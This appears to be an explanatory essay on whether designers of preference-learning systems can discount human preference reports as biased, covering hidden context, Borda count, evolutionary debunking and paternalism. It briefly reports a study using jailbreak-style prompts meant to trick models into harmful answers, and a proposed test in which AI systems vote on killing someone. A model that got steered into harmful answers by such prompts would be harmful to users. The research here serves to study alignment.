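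One case concerned a man who is attracted to other men but believes homosexuality is wrong. An observer could treat either the attraction or the belief as the real him. The researchers found that observers preferred the "good" side whether it was a feeling or a belief, so they weren't just applying a general rule such as "trust reflection over impulse".

A doctor who favours surgery could easily make the same mistake. If a frightened patient chooses radiation, the doctor may blame panic, but if an equally frightened patient chooses surgery, the doctor may conclude that the choice reflects what the patient really wants despite the fear. The doctor would sincerely believe she had discovered what each patient wanted.

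Warning a reviewer about her own bias may not help much. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported in 2002 that people consider themselves less prone to bias than others, a tendency they called the bias blind spot. A reviewer who examines her own thinking for bias will probably conclude that she has none.

Designers can test reviewers without asking them to judge their own bias. They can prepare two copies of a case in which a patient is anxious but repeats the figures correctly, and change only the treatment she picks. If reviewers flag 40% of the copies that end in radiation and 15% of those that end in surgery, the 25-point gap comes from their opinion of the treatments. The same test works on a language model used as the detector. The test needs cases in which the patient's reasons fit either choice, because reviewers would have good reason to flag a patient who says she can't face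 an operation and then picks surgery.

### Disagreement that looks like error

A report can also look mistaken because the annotator wants something different from everyone else. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't in the reward model's input. This includes the annotator's identity, the day, the criterion she was applying, and passing mental states that make her choose irrationally. The paper's mathematics treats all of these alike, and so does a learner trained only on the comparisons.

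In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, using customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Suppose that mentioning the grant annoys 80 students, which counts as a loss of 1 point each, and helps the other 20, which counts as a gain of 20 points each. The average is a gain of 3.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grant out, so the fitted score for mentioning it is 1.39 lower than for leaving it out.

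If the grant were worth only 2 points to the poorer students, the average would be −0.4 and the comparisons would look exactly the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone. A designer who removed annotators for giving unexpected answers would make matters worse, by deleting the only evidence that anyone needs the grant. (Averages can also go wrong, as they note, because they give a lot of power to whoever has the most extreme preferences.)

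They also prove that the standard method ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. Suppose 60 of 100 patients rank surgery first, radiation second and no treatment last. The other 40 rank radiation first, no treatment second and surgery last.

| | Against surgery | Against radiation | Against no treatment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
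| Surgery | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Radiation | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| No treatment | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The learner ranks radiation first, although most patients prefer surgery to it. That may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks radiation last. Suppose the designers decide that the 40 patients who prefer no treatment to surgery must be irrationally afraid, and drop them. Surgery then wins every comparison. If the 40 were sincere, the designers have changed the recommendation by removing a minority, though they will probably describe this as removing bias.

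Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport. The 60 patients who want surgery could make it rank first by claiming to prefer no treatment to radiation, which would cut radiation's average to 40%. A quiz about the treatments would not expose these false reports, because the patients would pass it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest looking for hidden context before acting on it. Their method gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one, then computes r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. In a well-known dataset, some annotators judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. One version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

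A low r² is a sign that something unrecorded is affecting the reports, but designers can't tell from it whether that is error or disagreement. They can still respond without discounting anyone, by making the system cautious about answers with a wide range of scores. The researchers tried this on prompts that people had written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. The best cautious version did so for 13.4%, and was only two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness.

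People's aims also affect which questions they ask. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about obscure topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A detector trained mostly on other users' ratings might flag the experts' ratings as biased toward impressive language.

Their experiment used the same two kinds of data, with labels added so that every prompt had a judgement by each criterion. They varied how often a user's aim matched the kind of prompt. When the two always matched, as when people concerned about harm wrote only provocative prompts, all three reward models failed on unfamiliar combinations of aim and prompt, with accuracy just under 55% where guessing would give 50%. Mixing prompts and aims in the training data helped every model.

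These models knew each user's aim, which a real system usually wouldn't, so the problem is probably harder in practice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts at random and asking users to explain their preferences, both of which would help with discounting. If only experts see the technical questions, a high flag rate could be due to the experts or to the questions, and collecting more data the same way won't show which.

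### Standards that discount too much

Some standards would discount sound reports even if designers applied them perfectly. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that people's values are unjustified because of how they evolved. In their example, someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she once took a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but she no longer has good reason to hold it. Debunkers argue that natural selection is like the pill, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

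If the argument for discounting values that evolution may have shaped applies to all values, a learner that accepted it would give every report a weight of zero, leaving the AI system with nothing to aim at. The designers can't avoid this by telling the system to follow the true moral theory, because their judgement that it should do so is another value that evolution may have shaped.

Narrower arguments target particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Dale and Saad suggest that such an argument might justify excluding the preferences of people whose views depend heavily on hostility to outsiders. It could also justify restoring excluded reports, if it turned out that people had excluded digital minds only because of an evolved prejudice. But a narrow argument can end up being applied to values it did not target. A system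 that learns to reject favouritism towards one's own species because it comes from tribal instincts might go on to reject people's special concern for their friends and family.

A more basic objection for value learning is that the pill story doesn't fit preference reports. The pill undermines the belief about where baobabs come from because it has nothing to do with where they come from. But a patient who says she dreads an early death is reporting on herself, and her report is accurate if she does dread it, whether the dread came from evolution, her upbringing or a film. Debunking can't show that she lacks the value, though it might still matter to Dale and Saad's own question of which values an AI system should follow.

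More ordinary standards can discount sound reports in the same way. Every report has causes other than the options, including the wording and the speaker's mood and past experiences. A learner that discounts reports whenever it finds such a cause will eventually discount them all. Before discounting a report, it needs a reason to think that the cause it found made the report inaccurate.

Dale and Saad think AI systems should err towards changing their values too little in response to debunking arguments, because a good response won't make a dangerous system safe, but a bad one could make a safe system dangerous. The same caution is appealing when discounting preference reports, since a learner that keeps a doubtful report can always lower its weight later. But the case for caution is weaker here, because keeping biased reports also does damage.

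They also propose a test that designers could adapt, using a panel of AI systems that have different moral outlooks and can act only if they agree. The researchers would give the panel invented evidence that people think premature death is bad only because of how they evolved. The panel would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. A simpler version would apply a proposed standard to reports that nobody doubts, such as a wish not to be in pain. If the standard flags many of these as biased, the designers should fix it before using it.

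### The charge of paternalism

Designers who discount a person's report assume they know what she wants better than she does, which critics call paternalism. *Whose Preferences?*, a set of slides for the Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, accepts some of this under the name "structured paternalism". A system would respect preferences by default, but could override those that would seriously harm other people, that resulted from fatigue or manipulation, or that would do collective damage if many people acted on them. It would always have to explain the override, document the harm and allow an appeal.

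The safeguards are good, but the list mixes reasons to doubt a report, such as fatigue, with reasons not to act on an accurate one, such as harm to others. The slides describe a hypothetical AI assistant for academics who review each other's papers, one of whom likes writing harsh reviews. If the assistant openly declines to help with those reviews, he can appeal. Appealing is harder if the designers instead log his preference as a bias, because nobody has openly refused him anything.

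The best reply to the charge is that taking a report at face value can also defeat the person's wishes. A learner that took the answers of the Milan students who miscounted the deaths at face value would recommend a treatment they didn't want. Few people would resent having such a mistake pointed out. The charge is therefore weak when the person agrees she made an error, which is what the revision test checks. It is much stronger when she never learns that her answer was given less weight, as is usual for annotators.

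Discounting can also burden some groups more than others. According to the slides, an overworked reviewer's preferences change with her workload, and a model that assumes stable preferences will treat those changes as irrational. The reviewers affected are more often junior or caring for someone at home. The assistant then serves them worse, they use it less, and it learns even less about them. In the slides' simple model of this loop, a 10% advantage for one group grows to 40% after 15 rounds. That figure is illustrative and not based on data, but the mechanism is plausible.

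### A checking procedure

Designers should keep every original report and its original weight, so they can undo any discounting that turns out to be wrong. They can then run the following checks.

**Reviewers can audit the flags by hand.** They read 100 flagged reports and 100 others, mixed together and unlabelled, along with any reasons people gave. In the opening example, they would find about 66 sound reports among the flagged ones, give or take nine, and about two biased reports among the others, enough to show that most of the flags were wrong. But where no correct answer exists, the audit measures only how far the reviewers agree with the detector. Reversing the choice in some cases can show that the reviewers favour one option, but not which reviewer is right about a particular patient.

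Designers can compare how often the detector flags reports from different groups. Suppose it flags 12% of reports from annotators who work during the day and 30% from those who work at night. The designers should first give both groups the same randomly chosen questions, in case the night workers had been getting harder ones. If the gap remains, the night workers may be more tired, or they may have different values. Equal rates wouldn't show that the detector is accurate, because it could be equally wrong about both groups.

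One check is to ask a sample of people again when they are rested, using a clearer question. The sample should include people whose reports the detector didn't flag, since some people change their answers anyway. If 40% of the flagged group and 10% of the others change their answers, the detector is detecting something real. If the figures are 12% and 10%, it is detecting very little. A bias should make most of the changes go the same way, whereas noise in a close choice should make them go both ways.

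Someone who repeats her answer under the new conditions may have a settled preference, or the same bias may still be affecting her. If she changes her answer, she may have corrected a mistake or may never have had a settled preference. The new wording could also be biased and push everyone in the same direction.

The designers should rerun the learning with different standards for discounting reports. One run should discount nothing, one should discount only reports from people who misunderstood the facts, and at least one should use a standard that a reasonable critic would prefer. A result that holds in every run doesn't depend on the designers' favourite standard, but it could still depend on something that all the runs assume, such as each patient having a single ranking of the treatments.

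Designers should publish which conclusions change depending on which answers they discount. In the Milan replication, that choice determines whether surgery leads, radiation leads or the two nearly tie. Designers who publish only one of these results are presenting their own choice of standard as a finding about patients. If hardly any patients refused treatment altogether after reading either leaflet, that result would hold whichever answers were discounted, so a system could rely on it when advising most patients, while asking each one which treatment she wants.
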